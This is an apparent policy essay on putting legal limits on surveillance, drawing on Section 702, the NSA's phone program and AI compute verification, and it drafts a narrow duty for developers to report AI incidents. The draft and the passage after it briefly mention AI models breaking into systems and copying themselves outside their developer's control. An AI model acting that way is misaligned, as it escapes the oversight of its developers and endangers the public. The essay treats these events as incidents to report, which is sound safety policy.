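Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use a report to punish a pilot unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Pilots send in tens of thousands of reports a year, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected punishment.

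Having a civilian agency issue a rule is not a sufficient safeguard, because other parts of government may write it. The Commerce Department issued the November chip rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to a press release from BIS (2026), Commerce's export-control bureau. Data can also lose legal protection when it moves to an intelligence agency. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found in November 2026 that British intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law.

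#### Exclude speech and protest

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids US federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it exempts authorized law enforcement, where the danger is greatest, and it does not apply to local police departments like the one that wrote the Philadelphia bulletin. A better clause would prohibit treating lawful speech or protest as a sign of a threat. It should avoid the word "solely", which weakened Argentina's ban on political spying.

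#### Allow only the stated purpose

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and the FBI can search some of what it collects. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The rules already forbade these searches, but staff could still run them. The surest protection is to avoid collecting names, or to delete them quickly.

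AI makes this limit more important. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of fake AI personas to look for foreign interference, then using them to infiltrate protesters' private chats. Ball argues that the technology to do this already exists.

#### Require a court's approval

Judges kept the Buenos Aires police from using facial recognition, but a court that works in secret may be a much weaker check. For years, the American foreign intelligence court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records after hearing only the government's side. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized the program. Ball, who reported on the NSA's mass collection after Edward Snowden's leaks, writes that the only benefit the agency could show Congress was help in catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group.

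#### Set an expiry date

The same phone program shows how an expiration date can help limit surveillance. Congress had renewed the underlying section of the Patriot Act several times with few changes. But by the next deadline, in June 2015, the public knew about the program because Snowden had exposed it two years earlier, so legislators who wanted to keep the section had to agree to end bulk collection. The section lapsed in 2020.

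#### Publish figures on use

Annual counts of delayed-notice warrants let outsiders see that police mostly used them against drug crime. No comparable figure exists for Section 702. Intelligence officials told Congress they would estimate how many Americans' communications they were collecting, but in 2017 the director of national intelligence said this was not feasible. A law should specify in advance which figures an agency must report, because the agency may later say it never kept them.

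#### Reveal as little as possible

Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving certain missile plants, but they could not enter the plants. This protected military secrets and still made it hard to smuggle out a missile.

Data centers are harder to check from outside, but random sampling can help. The operator would keep a sealed log of everything the chips did. Inspectors would choose pieces of the log at random and rerun that work on a small computer that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. If 1 percent of the log were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The inspectors would never need to see the rest of the log. They would then use power meters to check whether the logged work accounted for all the electricity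 the chips had used.

Baker and colleagues warn that parts of such a system do not exist yet and that, unless much more research is done, cheats could get around the technical methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests building AI data centers separately from ordinary ones and from sensitive military sites, a simpler measure that governments could start on now. Inspectors would then see less that is unrelated to their inspection.

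### An incident-reporting duty, written twice

Suppose a legislature wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and an official drafts this:

> AI companies shall report to the Department of Homeland Security any incident involving AI that may threaten public safety or national security, with all relevant information. The Department may share reports as permitted by law.

A group of neighbors might use a chatbot to plan a march against a data center, and an employee at the AI company might report them to the Department to be safe. The Department could then pass their names and messages to a fusion center, which could add them to a file on "anti-technology extremists" even though nobody had broken the law. The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure had a similar weakness because it did not define "threat".

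A narrower draft might read:

1. The developer of any model on a public list must report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 24 hours if the model enters a computer system without permission, copies itself outside the developer's control, or gives someone substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction.
2. Lawful speech, protest and criticism of AI are not incidents or evidence of one.
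3. Reports describe the model, the fault and the damage. They leave out users' names and messages unless a judge finds probable cause that a particular user committed a crime.
4. The Center may share technical details only to stop an incident, warn its victims or prevent another.
5. The Center publishes the number of reports, recipients and court orders each year.
6. This duty ends after four years unless the legislature renews it.

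| Limit | Abuse it blocks | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian center | Police building files from raw reports | Officials may put pressure on the center |
| Short list of incidents, with speech excluded | Reports on the neighbors' march | A new kind of accident may not be on the list |
| Names only with a judge's approval | Searching the reports for critics | The judge may hear only the government's side |
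| One permitted purpose | Immigration or tax officers reusing the data | Someone has to audit what other agencies do with it |
| Annual figures | Quiet growth in the use of court orders | Totals may hide who the targets were |
| Expiry after four years | A duty that outlives its usefulness | Legislators may renew it without looking |

The narrow version would still have covered the break-ins of summer 2026. The Center would have learned within a day which model was responsible and how it got out, without needing anyone's chat history.

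### Do limits make the response too slow?

Court approval can take hours, because someone has to find a judge and the judge has to read the application. If a user is close to releasing a pathogen, that delay could cost many lives. The list of incidents could also miss a new danger, because the first sign of it may be something nobody thought to include.

Applying the limits only where they protect people is part of the answer. In the narrow draft, a developer can shut down its own model and send the technical report immediately, and a judge is involved only when officials want a name. The draft could also borrow from American wiretap law, which lets officers start listening at once in some emergencies if they apply to a judge within 48 hours. The Center could obtain a name the same way when lives are in immediate danger, but would have to delete it if the judge refused. The draft could also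 let the Center add a new type of incident for 90 days while the legislature considers it. The annual figures would need to count the uses of each exception separately, because emergencies might otherwise become routine.

This would not be enough for the worst case Bostrom describes, in which anyone can kill millions with ordinary materials and the authorities have no idea whom to look for. In that world, strict limits on surveillance could be disastrous. But most dangerous projects still depend on scarcer inputs, such as synthetic DNA or thousands of AI chips, and governments can watch those closely without watching everybody.

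Bostrom also argues that a well-meant surveillance project begun in a calm period might be less dangerous than one begun in a panic. Leicht is much more suspicious of security agencies, but wants Congress to act early for a similar reason, and cites the Patriot Act as an example of what legislators pass when they are rushed.
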